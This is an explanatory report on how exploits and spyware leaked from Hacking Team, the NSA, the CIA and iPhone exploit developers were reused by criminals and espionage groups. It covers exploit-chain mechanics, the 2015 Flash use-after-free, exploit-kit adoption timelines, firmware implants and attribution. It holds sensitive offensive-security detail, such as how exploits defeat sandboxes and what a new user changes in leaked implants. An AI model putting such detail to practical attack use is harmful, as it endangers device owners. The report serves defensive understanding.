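# How hacking tools stolen from security firms and intelligence agencies were reused by others

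## What these tools are, who makes them and how they get out

Intelligence agencies, and companies that sell to governments, write software for breaking into other people's phones and computers, intended for a small number of authorised users such as a spy agency or a police force. Since 2015, criminals, rival spies and unidentified hackers have obtained tools from an Italian spyware company, the US National Security Agency (NSA), a US security firm and the developers of iPhone exploits. They have used many of these tools against people the original owners never chose as targets. Some of this reuse began within days of a leak, and some continued for years after fixes were available for the flaws involved. AI companies now face a related problem with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

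### From a web page to spyware

Most of these tools depend on mistakes in ordinary software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do something its maker did not intend, and an exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to run an attacker's commands. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) cites estimates of 3 to 20 mistakes per 1,000 lines of code before thorough review, though only some mistakes are vulnerabilities and only some vulnerabilities are useful to an attacker.

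Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes an attack on iPhones from start to finish. In November 2025 an unidentified group set up a Snapchat-themed website to target users in Saudi Arabia. The page sent visitors on to the real Snapchat site, so they had little reason to be suspicious. Meanwhile, an invisible frame in the page fetched a loader, a small program that downloads exploits and starts them in order. The exploits belonged to DarkSword, an exploit chain in which each exploit defeats one layer of a device's protection.

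The first exploit used a flaw in the part of Apple's Safari browser that runs JavaScript, the language of programs in web pages. It let the attackers read and change the browser's memory. Apple's chips check a cryptographic signature on certain memory addresses to block this kind of tampering. A second exploit bypassed that check, which let the attackers run their own code in the browser. They still controlled very little, because Safari confines the component that displays web pages to a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the phone. A third exploit gave them access to the component that handles graphics, which has wider permissions, and a fourth to a system service for playing media, which has wider permissions still. The fifth used a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and gave the attackers control of the phone's memory.

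They then installed an implant, which is spyware or a backdoor that stays on a device after the exploit has opened it. This one, which Google calls GHOSTKNIFE, could copy messages, browser data and location history, take screenshots and record through the microphone. It also deleted crash reports that might have revealed the break-in. The exploits and the implant are separate software, so a new user can replace the implant and keep the exploits. Google found three different implants delivered with the same DarkSword exploits.

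A patch is an update from the software's maker that removes a vulnerability. Until the maker issues one, the vulnerability is called a zero-day, as is an exploit that relies on it. DarkSword used six vulnerabilities in all, because different versions of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, needed different browser exploits. Google says three were zero-days when attackers used them. A chain fails if any of its exploits fails. Apple fixed the flaws behind the fourth and fifth exploits in iOS 18.7.2, before it fixed the browser flaw, so a phone with that update would have stopped the attack partway through.

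### Who builds them, and why they keep quiet

Intelligence agencies write some of these tools themselves. The best-known are the NSA exploits that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing in 2016. Contractors also write exploits for agencies, and brokers buy exploits and resell them, usually to governments. Spyware vendors sell exploits together with the implant and the means of controlling it. Other firms make red-team tools, which security testers use to imitate attackers with the client's permission. The US security firm FireEye wrote such tools for its own testers, and hackers stole them in 2020.

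In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. For the first time since Google began tracking zero-days, its analysts traced more of them to spyware vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. They traced nine to groups that were probably or certainly after money. The count covers only detected attacks, so the true number is probably higher.

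A vulnerability is most useful to an attacker while it is a zero-day, meaning that the software's maker doesn't know about it. An attacker can use old exploits against an organisation that neglects its updates, but needs a zero-day against one that installs every patch promptly. If the owner of a zero-day reports it, the maker can issue a patch, and the vulnerability soon stops working against the best-defended targets. Owners therefore keep zero-days secret, which leaves everyone else who runs the software exposed, including a government's own citizens when the government is the owner.

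Whether keeping a flaw secret is defensible depends partly on how often other people find the same one. Ablon and Bogart, of the US research organisation RAND, obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. On average, a vulnerability stayed out of public knowledge for 6.9 years after its discovery, although a quarter became public in less than about a year and a half. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile. One can read this as a case for keeping zero-days, since reporting a flaw protects the public only a little if adversaries hold different ones. Ablon and Bogart also set out the opposing view, that any chance of an adversary finding the same flaw is too high when the consequences could be severe.

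Both arguments concern independent discovery. Theft differs because the thief gets exactly the vulnerabilities that the owner chose to keep, along with working code to exploit them. The rates also date from before AI models could do much of the work of finding vulnerabilities, so today's may be quite different.

### Five ways out

Tools have left their owners' control by at least five routes.

- Someone breaks in and publishes the contents, as an unknown hacker did in July 2015 to Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company whose archives, according to Moran and Koehl (2015), in *The Italian Connection*, included previously unknown exploits.
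- An insider sells them, as Peter Williams, a manager at the US defence contractor L3Harris, admitted in 2025 to doing when he pleaded guilty to selling trade secrets to a Russian exploit broker.
- Someone on the receiving end of an attack copies the tool, which is the likeliest origin of Jian, a Chinese group's version of an NSA exploit for Windows.
- Someone captures the tool from a website that is using it to attack visitors, which is how DarkSword came to be public in 2026.
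- Criminals pirate a commercial product, as they have done for years with the red-team tool Cobalt Strike.

How much outsiders get depends on how the tools leak. The Hacking Team archives held internal communications as well as tools. A person who captures an attack from a website gets only what the server sends out, but that can be nearly everything. Attackers often use a watering hole, a legitimate website secretly altered to attack its visitors, which means sending their exploits to strangers' devices. Encrypting the exploits gives limited protection, because a device must receive or work out the key to run them.

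*Coruna*, by the Russian security firm Kaspersky, describes an iPhone exploit kit of the same name. The kit is a packaged set of exploits that checks a visitor's device and delivers the one that fits. When Google published the kit's web addresses in March 2026, some of them still worked, and Kaspersky's researchers used those addresses to collect and decrypt all of its components. The code also referred to exploits for older, 32-bit devices, but those files were missing.

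### Three things to reuse

Someone who obtains a tool can reuse the exploit code itself, the knowledge of the vulnerability, or the technique.

The code is the quickest to use, but it also stops working most easily. It works only on unpatched devices, and often only on the exact versions it was written for, because an exploit may depend on where particular items sit in memory. An ordinary update can move those items without fixing the vulnerability. DarkSword's developers had to add new memory positions to one of their browser exploits before it supported iOS 18.7, although the vulnerability was still there. On machines that nobody updates, old code can keep working for years.

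Knowledge of the vulnerability outlasts any particular piece of code. Someone who understands the flaw can write a new exploit for another version of the software, or one that security software does not recognise. In Ablon and Bogart's records, developers with a usable vulnerability took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit, with a range of 1 to 955 days. A patch makes the knowledge useless against updated devices, but it also spreads that knowledge, since anyone can compare the software before and after the patch and work out the flaw from what the maker changed.

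That comparison used to be slow work for specialists. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 18 security patches for the JavaScript component of the Firefox browser. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in roughly 12 hours. The researchers then tried 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is secret, and the same model built eight more exploits at an average cost of about $2,000. The Firefox test used only the JavaScript component, so an attack on the whole browser would need further steps. Even so, an attacker with such a model needs stolen code much less once a patch is out. A stolen zero-day is most useful before then, when there is no patch to study.

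A technique is a method for defeating a layer of protection, and it can work with many vulnerabilities. DarkSword's developers, for example, wrote their whole attack in JavaScript, so they didn't have to defeat the protections that stop an iPhone from running unsigned programs. Another developer could take the same approach with other flaws, even after the original ones are patched. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) warns that several groups have acquired advanced techniques from the Coruna kit and can combine them with newly found vulnerabilities. A technique usually stays useful until the maker redesigns the protection or adds one that blocks a whole class of exploits. That takes more work than a patch, so techniques tend to last longest of the three.

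### How researchers recognise reuse

The simplest test uses a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. If two files have the same hash, they are for practical purposes identical. But changing a single character produces a different hash, so the test misses any copy that its new user has altered. Researchers then have to compare the code.

Copied code tends to carry traces of its origin. During 2025 Google found Coruna with three different users, and recognised it each time by the same JavaScript framework, which disguised text and numbers in the same unusual way. Comments, the notes that programmers leave in their code, are another clue. Coruna's exploits contained comments in native English, whereas the modules that the third user ran to steal cryptocurrency wrote their log messages in Chinese, which points to different authors. One group using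 DarkSword left a comment in Russian about a setting "if uid is still needed". Google took this to mean that the group did not know whether later stages of the attack required the setting, which suggests that the group had not written the exploit chain.

Kaspersky's case for linking Coruna to Operation Triangulation, an earlier spying campaign, rests on unnecessary checks left in Coruna's code. In 2023 the firm had exposed Triangulation, which infected iPhones on its own office network. One of Coruna's five kernel exploits closely resembled an exploit from that campaign. Apple had blocked the exploit in a test version of iOS 16.5, yet Coruna's copy checked for iOS 17.2 and for processors released months later, even though it could not work on them. Kaspersky found that all five kernel exploits shared the same source code. The developers had added the checks for newer exploits, and when they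 rebuilt the kit, the checks appeared in the old exploit too. In a separate statement, Kaspersky (2026) said it was confident that the same author had created the kernel exploits in Coruna and Triangulation.

The two exploits also used the same vulnerabilities, but that alone would have proved little. As Kaspersky pointed out, the details had long been public, and other researchers had written their own exploits without seeing the Triangulation code. Two groups can also find an unpublished flaw independently. In 2024 Microsoft found that North Korean hackers had used a Windows kernel vulnerability that, according to an earlier report, attackers were already exploiting. Microsoft could find no connection between the two sets of attacks beyond the flaw. It suggested that either both groups had discovered the flaw independently, known as a "bug collision", or a single researcher had told more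 than one group about it. Collisions accumulate over time. In Ablon and Bogart's records, the overlap with outside discoveries was typically below 1 per cent over 90 days and reached 40 per cent over the full 14 years.

Shared code is much better evidence of a common source, but it does not show how the code spread. Google could not determine how Coruna passed from one user to another, though it suspected a second-hand market in exploits.

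### Why one group has several names

Reports on these cases often use different names for the same hackers. The Chinese group that the US security firm Proofpoint calls TA412 is also known as JungleBamboo, Violet Typhoon, APT31 and TIDE CASTLE. Branding plays some part, but Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report* (2025) gives a better reason. Each firm names the activity it has observed, and firms observe different things. Two names are easy to match when both firms have watched the same attack, but often they have not, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) cautions that exact equivalents are rarely possible.

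Names also change. Google began calling APT31 TIDE CASTLE only in July 2026. It reserves the prefix UNC, for "uncategorized", for activity in the early stages of investigation. One such label is UNC6353, which it gives to suspected Russian spies who used both Coruna and DarkSword. A group labelled this way may later turn out to be one that already has a name. Counting the names in published reports therefore tends to overstate how many separate groups reused a tool.

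## Hacking Team's Flash exploits in July 2015

Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold spyware to police forces and intelligence agencies. The spyware let them read encrypted files and messages on a target's device, and the company also supplied the exploits for installing it. In July 2015, an intruder published the company's archives. Threatpost (2015) reported that the leaked invoices included some for sales to Sudan, Ethiopia and other countries under sanctions.

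On Sunday 5 July the intruder took over the company's Twitter account and used it to advertise a download of roughly 400 GB. It contained emails, invoices, audio recordings and source code, according to Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day*. Some of the source code was for the company's spyware, and other people later built new spyware from it. Over the next two weeks, researchers searching the files found six unpatched vulnerabilities. Two were in Windows, one was in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser, and three were in Adobe's Flash Player, the browser add-on that then played much of the web's video and animation.

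Hacking Team's spokesman, Eric Rabe, said that week that the company had lost control over who used its technology. In a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Hacking Team’s Flash Player Zero-Day Spotted in Attacks Prior to Breach*, he warned that terrorists and extortionists could now deploy it if they had the technical ability. The Flash exploits required little technical ability to use.

### How the first Flash exploit worked

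The first Flash vulnerability is listed as CVE-2015-5119 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Flash ran programs written in ActionScript, and the flaw was in how Flash handled byte arrays, which are resizable lists of one-byte numbers. SonicWall's *0-day Flash Exploit From Hacking Team Data Leak* (2015) describes the sequence. The attacker's program assigns a value to one position in an array, and Flash saves the array's current address in memory. Because the value is an object rather than a number, Flash then runs the object's "valueOf" function to get a number.

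Programmers can write their own version of that function. The attacker's version makes the array longer, so Flash moves it to a bigger block of memory and frees the old block. The function then returns a number, and Flash writes that number to the address it saved at the start, which is now in the freed block.

Programmers call this mistake a use-after-free. It is dangerous because an attacker can put something else in the freed memory. If that is another list, one misplaced byte can change the list's recorded length. Flash will then let the attacker's program read and write memory well past the list's real end, which is usually enough to run code of the attacker's choice. SonicWall called the flaw "very easy to exploit" because the attacker could predict and control the address. Threatpost quoted Nick Cano of the security company Bromium, who traced the method to a 2014 attack that used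 ActionScript to exploit a use-after-free in Internet Explorer.

*Adobe Flash ActionScript 3 ByteArray use-after-free vulnerability* (Dormann, 2015) lists every Flash version from 9.0, released in 2006, to 18.0.0.194 as vulnerable to the flaw. Almost everyone with Flash was therefore exposed, including people who had installed every update.

Taking control of Flash in a sandboxed browser did not give an attacker control of the whole computer, so Hacking Team paired its Flash exploit with one for a flaw in a Windows font component that ran in the kernel (CVE-2015-2387). Microsoft considered the risk from the font flaw limited because nobody could take over a machine with it alone, but the same download contained the Flash exploit, so attackers could use the two together.

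### A finished product with instructions

The leaked package included a demonstration that used the flaw to open the Windows calculator, a common and harmless way to prove that an exploit can run a program. To run a different program, a new user only had to replace that last step. Trend Micro also found a release version with real attack code. According to Cano, the package had ready-made code for 32-bit and 64-bit Windows and for 64-bit Macs, as well as ways around EMET, a free Microsoft tool that blocked common methods of attack.

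A readme file listed the affected versions and browsers. Jean Taggart, a researcher at the US security firm Malwarebytes, said in TechRepublic's *Hacking Team breach leads security researchers to unexpected insights* (2015) that the documentation seemed to be for customers who could not find or develop zero-days themselves. Many of Hacking Team's customers probably lacked that ability.

The package automated the attack with a simple web form, which researchers at the security firm Trustwave described in LevelBlue's *A Flash Exploit (CVE-2015-5119) From the Hacking Team Leak* (2015). The user supplied the program to install on the victim's computer, and the tool generated either a web page on a disposable server or a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file that fetched the Flash exploit from such a server when the victim opened it. The researchers thought Hacking Team had provided the form for its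 customers, because it appeared to have run on a public server.

People who reused the exploit still needed malware to install, a way to reach victims and, preferably, a way to hide their code from security software. Professional criminals already had all three. In *CVE-2015-5119(Recent Adobe Flash 0-day) Exploit in the wild*, SonicWall analysed a sample from the Nuclear exploit kit whose scrambled outer layer decrypted and ran the exploit.

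### From the download to the exploit kits

In 2015, exploit kit developers charged other criminals to deliver malware through their kits. Taggart explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *#BlackHat* (2015) that a kit's popularity and price depended on how many computers it infected, and that zero-days gave the highest infection rates. Developers therefore had good reason to spend a night adding a free zero-day that came with instructions.

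- Sunday 5 July: The intruder published the files.
- Monday 6 July: A researcher using the name webDEViL tweeted about the Flash exploit and its "nice readme". Adobe learned of the flaw the same day. It later credited Google's Project Zero team and the researcher Morgan Marquis-Boire with the report.
- Tuesday 7 July: A module for the exploit appeared in Metasploit, an open-source framework that security testers use to run exploits. At 15:23 Pacific time, test computers at Malwarebytes recorded an attack from the Neutrino exploit kit, and 17 minutes later one from Angler. Trend Micro found the exploit in Angler and in Nuclear.
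- Wednesday 8 July: Adobe's patch came out at about 12:13 Pacific time.
- Thursday 9 July: Trend Micro found the exploit in a fourth kit, Magnitude, according to *Hacking Team Flash Zero-Day Integrated Into Exploit Kits* (2016).
- Friday 10 July: Late in the day, researchers identified a second Flash zero-day in the files, CVE-2015-5122.
- Saturday 11 July: By 9 in the morning Pacific time, Angler was delivering an exploit for it, as an update to Malwarebytes' *Another Hacking Team Flash Player 0day Uncovered (UPDATED)* (2015) records. Researchers also found a third Flash zero-day, CVE-2015-5123.
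- Monday 13 July: Neutrino's developers added the second exploit.
- Tuesday 14 July: The developers of Nuclear and RIG added it a few hours before Adobe patched both remaining Flash flaws. Microsoft patched the Windows font flaw and the Internet Explorer flaw (CVE-2015-2425) the same day.
- Monday 20 July: Microsoft issued an emergency patch for a second Windows flaw, CVE-2015-2426, which Trend Micro's researchers had found in the files.

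Criminals therefore had more than 20 hours with the first exploit before anyone could install a patch. The attacks may have begun even earlier, since the times only show when Malwarebytes' test computers encountered the exploit kits. Malwarebytes called it one of the fastest cases on record.

The kits installed whatever their customers had paid for. Malwarebytes saw Neutrino install malware that turned computers into proxies for other people's traffic, while Nuclear and Magnitude delivered ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Angler delivered either a password stealer or the CryptoWall ransomware. Hacking Team had sold the exploit for spying on selected individuals, but within two days of the leak the kits were using it to infect anyone who had an ordinary version of Flash and opened a malicious web page.

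The exploit for the second flaw had been in the public download since 5 July, but nobody is known to have reused it during the first five days. Once researchers had pointed it out, Angler's developers needed less than a day to adopt it. The slow part was apparently finding the exploit among 400 GB of files, and the researchers who publicised it saved criminals that search. They also alerted Adobe and the public. If they had kept it secret, anyone who found the exploit privately could have gone on using it.

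The Microsoft flaws support the same reading. Trend Micro's *The Hacking Team Leak, Zero-Days, Patches, and More Zero-Days [updated]* (2015) reported the Internet Explorer flaw after a fix was out, and reported no known attacks using it. By then, the flaw had been in the public files for nine days. It may also have been less attractive to criminals, who already had Flash exploits that worked in several browsers.

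Knowing about the first flaw would have helped anyone looking for the other two. According to Zscaler's *Hacking Team Leak, Flash 0day, Exploit Payloads And More* (2015), all three exploits used the same trick with the "valueOf" function. In the second, the function freed a text box, and in the third, a bitmap image. Flash then kept using the freed object. Adobe's first patch fixed only one of the three flaws.

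Patching reduced the attacks, though not at once. Detection figures from the Finnish security firm F-Secure, published in Patricia's *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* (2015), show that Flash attacks rose between 6 and 9 July, began to fall about two days after the patch, then jumped again when Angler's developers added the second exploit. Developers of smaller kits added the second exploit even after Adobe had patched it. *CVE-2015-5122 ... and Exploit Kits* (2015), a log by a French researcher known as Kafeine, records it in the NullHole kit on 22 July and in the Spartan kit in September.

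It is less clear how many developers adapted the exploit themselves. Malwarebytes' software blocked Neutrino and Angler at different steps of the attack, which suggests that their developers had adapted it separately. But F-Secure found that the Flash files in Angler and another kit, HanJuan, were almost identical, and noted existing speculation that the people behind those two kits were connected.

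### Spies reused it too

Espionage groups began using the exploits as quickly as criminals did. In *Demonstrating Hustle*, published in July 2015, FireEye reported that two Chinese groups, APT3 and APT18, had used the first exploit in separate phishing campaigns before Adobe patched the flaw. ("APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled group that pursues chosen targets over long periods.) Between them, the groups targeted organisations in aerospace and defence, construction and engineering, education, energy, health and biotechnology, high technology, telecommunications and transport, as well as non-profits.

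APT18, also known as Wekby, sent emails with the subject "Important: Flash update" while Adobe was preparing the real update, according to findings by the security company Volexity reported in SecurityWeek. The group was already the main suspect in the theft of 4.5 million patient records from a US hospital company. It had reportedly got in through Heartbleed, an already public flaw in widely used encryption software, so it may have made a habit of quickly using flaws that others had discovered.

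APT3 had less need of a free exploit, because it had recently used a Flash zero-day of its own. Unit 42, the research team of the US firm Palo Alto Networks, noted this when it linked the two attacks. (APT3 also came to use tools from the NSA.) A group with its own zero-days still benefits from using a public one, because doing so does not risk exposing anything it wants to keep secret. Once dozens of criminals are using the same exploit, its use is also weak evidence of who is behind an attack.

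The Russian group Sednit, also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear, reused Hacking Team's Flash and Windows exploits within a few days of the leak. *Sednit APT Group Meets Hacking Team*, published on 10 July 2015 on WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the Slovak security firm ESET, compares the two groups' code. A victim whose Flash Player was vulnerable first received a small backdoor, which Sednit used to check that it had reached the intended person. The backdoor contained Hacking Team's Windows exploit. The exploit's logic was unchanged, but small differences in the code suggested that Sednit had compiled it from the leaked source code.

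Other groups also used the leaked exploits. Kaspersky found Darkhotel, a group known for attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi, delivering a leaked Flash exploit from a compromised website, according to Eye of Riyadh's *Darkhotel cyberespionage group boosts attacks with exploit leaked from Hacking Team*. On 14 July, the day Adobe released its second patch, FireEye noticed an attack on organisations in Japan that used the second flaw, SecurityWeek reported. A month later, *Chinese Cyber Espionage APT Group Leveraging Recently Leaked Hacking Team Exploits* (Desai, 2015) described a Chinese group using the leaked exploits against a financial services firm, well after patches were available.

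### Did several groups share a supplier?

Many groups were using the exploits at once, but in *The Italian Connection* (August 2015), Ned Moran and Ben Koehl concluded that some had not adapted the leaked code themselves. They inferred that an unknown party had built at least two generators, programs that produce ready-to-use attack files, and that several espionage operators, whom they believed to be in China, had shared the generators. They called the unknown party a "digital quartermaster", after the officer who issues equipment to soldiers.

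A shared source of exploits is consistent with FireEye's description of APT3 and APT18 as running separate campaigns, since two groups can choose their own targets and write their own emails while getting their exploits from the same place. It would also help explain the speed, because one capable developer could equip several groups in the time each would have needed to do the work alone.

The evidence that the groups shared tools is stronger than the evidence that they had a common supplier. After 5 July, similarities in the exploit itself could not link the groups, because everyone had started from the same public code. Only features that were not in the leak could do so, such as the way a generator packs the exploit together with the malware. As with the shared code in Coruna, even shared packaging would not show how the groups obtained the program. A government office might have issued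 it, a contractor might have sold it, or one group might have passed it to the others. The word "quartermaster" suggests a government office, but Moran and Koehl could not say who built the generators. The operators' location is also a judgment about attribution, which shared tools make harder because files that look alike may come from different groups.

### Attacks before the leak

On 7 July Adobe said it had no sign that anyone was using the first flaw in attacks, according to Goodin's *Hacking Team leak releases potent Flash 0day into the wild*. Trend Micro then searched its records and found that someone had been using the flaw for at least two weeks.

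In late June, someone had tried several exploits against a user in South Korea. The user had apparently received emails with attached documents that linked to a website in the United States. The user's computer downloaded the Flash zero-day from that site several times in one week. Other people had visited the same site from 22 June onwards, most of them in South Korea and one in Japan. Trend Micro thought they were probably targets too but could not confirm it.

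The code was very similar to the leaked version, except that it carried a malicious payload. Trend Micro analyst Weimin Wu concluded that the attacker had access to Hacking Team's tools and code, according to Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s Flash 0-day exploit used against Korean targets*. The attacker could therefore have been a customer or a thief.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Leaked Hacking Team Flaw Used in Attacks Before Sunday Doxing* inferred from the attacks that Hacking Team had probably sold the exploit to customers. This is the simplest explanation, since the company's business was supplying such exploits. One customer with an obvious interest in South Korea was the country's National Intelligence Service, whose work includes domestic security and countering North Korean spies. *What We Know About the South Korea NIS’s Use of Hacking Team’s RCS* (2015), from Citizen Lab, a research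 group at the University of Toronto, describes how the service used the company's spyware. However, no public evidence ties the service to the June attacks, and Citizen Lab cautioned against assuming abuse merely because an agency has such software.

The malware in the June attacks does not show whether a Hacking Team customer carried them out. Trend Micro identified a downloader that fetched further trojans, whereas Hacking Team's customers usually installed the company's own spyware. But the web form in the leaked package accepted any program, so a customer could have used the exploit with different malware.

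Judging by the dates alone, an earlier theft is possible. *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, dates the intrusion to 22 May, a month before the first known visits to the attack site. The intruder, who used the name Phineas Fisher, could have used the exploit or passed it on during that month. There is no evidence of either, and someone profiting from a secret exploit would have had good reason not to publish it.

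The attacker may also have had no connection with Hacking Team. Portcullis Labs' *CVE-2015-5119 Flash ByteArray UaF* (2015) names Vitaliy Toropov as the person who found the flaw and wrote the exploit. If Toropov or a broker also sold it elsewhere, another buyer's code would have looked much like Hacking Team's. Hacking Team and the French exploit seller VUPEN both had exploits for a different Flash flaw, CVE-2015-0349, though Hacking Team may not have known this. Hacking Team's files contained an exploit with signs of use as early as 2013, and VUPEN used the same flaw at a hacking contest in 2015. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, has since concluded that governments can almost never be sure an exploit is theirs alone, partly because the market is opaque.

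## Leaked spyware code rebuilt into new spyware

Adobe's patches made Hacking Team's Flash exploits useless on updated computers, but no patch could disable the company's spyware, Remote Control System (RCS), whose source code had also leaked. Unlike an exploit, spyware does not depend on a flaw in other software. It mostly uses ordinary operating system functions, such as reading files, taking screenshots and recording sound, which Microsoft cannot simply remove because legitimate programs need them too. Anyone with the spyware code needs only another way to get it onto the target's computer, such as a new exploit, an old one if the computer is unpatched, or an email that persuades the target to run a program.

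The main defence is security software that recognises the implant. Once spyware has leaked, antivirus companies can study and block it. But their products often look for particular features of a file, and someone with the source code can change those features.

### What a new user has to change

An implant sends what it collects to a server and receives commands from it, so a new user must first replace the server's address. The implant and the server usually encrypt their messages and use digital keys to check each other's identity. The new user needs to replace these keys too, because otherwise anyone else with the leak could impersonate the server. Finally, the new user has to change whatever security software recognises, such as file names, error messages and other fixed text.

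The new user can keep most of the rest of the leaked code, including the parts that record keystrokes, steal passwords and hide the implant. How much work this takes depends on what leaked. A builder, a program that produces finished implants from an operator's settings, can automate much of it. Source code takes more skill to use but lets the new user change anything.

Some groups reused only parts of the leaked code. In 2018 the Israeli security firm Intezer found a criminal group, which it called Iron, spreading ransomware and programs that mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. *Iron cybercrime group uses a new Backdoor based on HackingTeam’s RCS* (Paganini, 2018) reports that the group's backdoor used RCS code, including a check for virtual machines, the simulated computers on which researchers often examine malware. Intezer's head of research, Ari Eitan, said in CyberScoop's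 *Chinese group said to use HackingTeam tools to spread ransomware, cryptominers* that such reuse had become rare. Adapting the old code took more than copying and pasting, and criminals had easier code to choose from.

### Callisto used a ready-made installer

The Callisto group needed much less skill. In October 2015, three months after the leak, it sent a handful of people fake warnings that Google was about to remove their Gmail accounts, with a link to a page that collected their passwords. In early 2016 the group emailed other targets from real accounts, which it had probably taken over this way. The accounts belonged to people helping to organise a conference on European security, and the emails offered invitations or draft agendas for it. F-Secure's *Callisto Group* (2017) describes these emails as convincing enough to fool skilled and alert users.

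The attached Word documents contained Scout, the RCS implant that Hacking Team's customers used for a first look at a target's computer. Scout could collect basic system information, take screenshots and install further malware. The documents used no exploit, so the target had to click an icon and, in recent versions of Word, accept a warning before Scout would run.

The known targets were military personnel, government officials, journalists and think tanks in Europe and the South Caucasus. According to CyberScoop, the BBC reported that the UK's Foreign Office was among them. F-Secure had no evidence that Scout had infected anyone, and noted that most antivirus products already recognised RCS. The group's last known use of the malware was in February 2016.

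Every known Callisto attachment carried a variant of Scout, but researchers disagree about how the group made it. F-Secure concluded that the group used Hacking Team's leaked installers to set up its own copy of the whole system, a process that public blog posts explained step by step. Kafka (2018), a researcher at ESET, writes in *From Hacking Team to hacked team to...?* that Callisto reused the source code, but for this cites F-Secure's report, which specifically concluded that the group did not. It is therefore more likely that the group used the installers, which required almost no programming skill.

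F-Secure did not identify the group. It found links to servers hosting online shops for controlled substances, and traces of Russia, Ukraine and China in the group's infrastructure. Much firmer evidence came in December 2023, when British, American and Australian agencies attributed the group to Russia's FSB security service in a joint advisory, NCSC's *Russian FSB cyber actor Star Blizzard continues worldwide spear-phishing campaigns*. The advisory treats Callisto, Star Blizzard, SEABORGIUM, COLDRIVER, TA446, TAG-53 and BlueCharlie as one group.

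Shields (2024), in *Russian threat group COLDRIVER expands its targeting of Western officials*, reports that Google saw COLDRIVER using the leaked spyware, Scout, in 2015 and 2016. If so, the group began using it within six months of the leak, slightly earlier than F-Secure's account suggests. The group is also known as Callisto and Star Blizzard, and Google labels it UNC4057. Google knew of no custom malware from the group until SPICA, a backdoor the group had probably been using since November 2022. The leak therefore gave a group that mostly stole passwords a working implant years before it is known to have written one. The group, also known as TA446, later used a leaked iPhone exploit kit.

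### An implant in the motherboard

Hacking Team's archives also contained code for hiding an implant in a computer's firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine and loads the operating system. In modern computers, firmware usually follows a standard called UEFI and sits on a chip soldered to the motherboard. Reinstalling Windows, or even replacing the hard drive, doesn't change what is on that chip, so an implant there can put spyware back on a freshly cleaned computer.

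Hacking Team's firmware implant was called VectorEDK. Kaspersky's *MosaicRegressor*, published in October 2020, describes altered firmware that contained four extra components, and compares them with the leaked source code:

- The loader, which starts the main component just before Windows loads, was based on Hacking Team's loader.
- The driver that reads and writes files on a Windows disk was Hacking Team's own.
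- The component that marks the firmware as infected was based on another part of VectorEDK.
- The main component was mostly new, with a little code from a Hacking Team program.

The main component looked for the drive that held Windows and wrote a file called IntelUpdate.exe to the startup folder. If someone deleted the file, the firmware put it back. The attackers kept the difficult part of VectorEDK, the code that runs before Windows starts, but replaced Hacking Team's spyware with their own, which Kaspersky named MosaicRegressor. MosaicRegressor fetched further components from the attackers' servers as needed, including one that collected the victim's recent documents.

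Kaspersky found several dozen victims of MosaicRegressor between 2017 and 2019. They were diplomats and non-governmental organisations in Africa, Asia and Europe, all with some connection to North Korea. Only two had the firmware implant, both in 2019. Language traces in the code pointed to Chinese-speaking attackers. One server address also suggested a link to groups that use a backdoor called Winnti, but Kaspersky had low confidence in this link.

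The firmware implant infected few computers, perhaps because it was hard to install. Under Hacking Team's instructions, someone with physical access had to start the target's computer from a USB stick. Kaspersky could not tell whether the attackers had done this or had sent the altered firmware remotely. Its products could detect the implant but did not remove it automatically, because rewriting firmware can damage a computer. Victims might have to rewrite the firmware themselves or replace the motherboard.

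Kaspersky had not seen VectorEDK in an attack before, although the code had been public for four years by the time of these infections. One part of the code, Hacking Team's driver for Windows disks, had already reappeared in LoJax, a firmware implant that researchers found in 2018 and traced to the Russian group Sednit.

### The CIA's Hive becomes xdr33

In 2017 WikiLeaks published two series of US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) files that Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, had given it. Vault 7, which began in March, consisted mainly of documents about the agency's hacking tools. Vault 8 began in November and contained source code, starting with that of a tool called Hive. Security Affairs' *Experts spotted a backdoor that borrows code from CIA’s Hive malware* describes Hive as a covert communications system through which other CIA malware sent back stolen information and received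 instructions.

On 21 October 2022, almost five years after the source code came out, a honeypot, or decoy computer set up to attract attacks, caught a program built from it. The honeypot belonged to 360 Netlab, a research team at the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360. The attackers had used an already public vulnerability in equipment from F5, a US company whose products manage network traffic. None of the antivirus products on VirusTotal, which scans files with many at once, recognised the program.

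360 Netlab's *Heads up! Xdr33, A Variant Of CIA's HIVE Attack Kit Emerges*, published in January 2023, compares xdr33 with Hive's source code. Both programs had the same two main tasks. They regularly sent details of the infected device to a server, and they watched network traffic for a specially constructed message containing the address of another server, which they then connected to. Hive numbered each kind of device information, and xdr33 kept that numbering and added two kinds. Xdr33's version number was 34 and the leaked code's was 29, so someone may have already revised it several times.

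The new users had also expanded some functions, added commands, and changed the format of the trigger message. They made new certificates, which the implant and its server used to identify themselves, from templates in the leaked files. The templates already included the disguise that made the traffic look related to Kaspersky. One certificate contained the name "xdr33", which 360 Netlab adopted for the malware. The certificates' dates suggest that the operation began after 7 October 2022, two weeks before the honeypot caught it.

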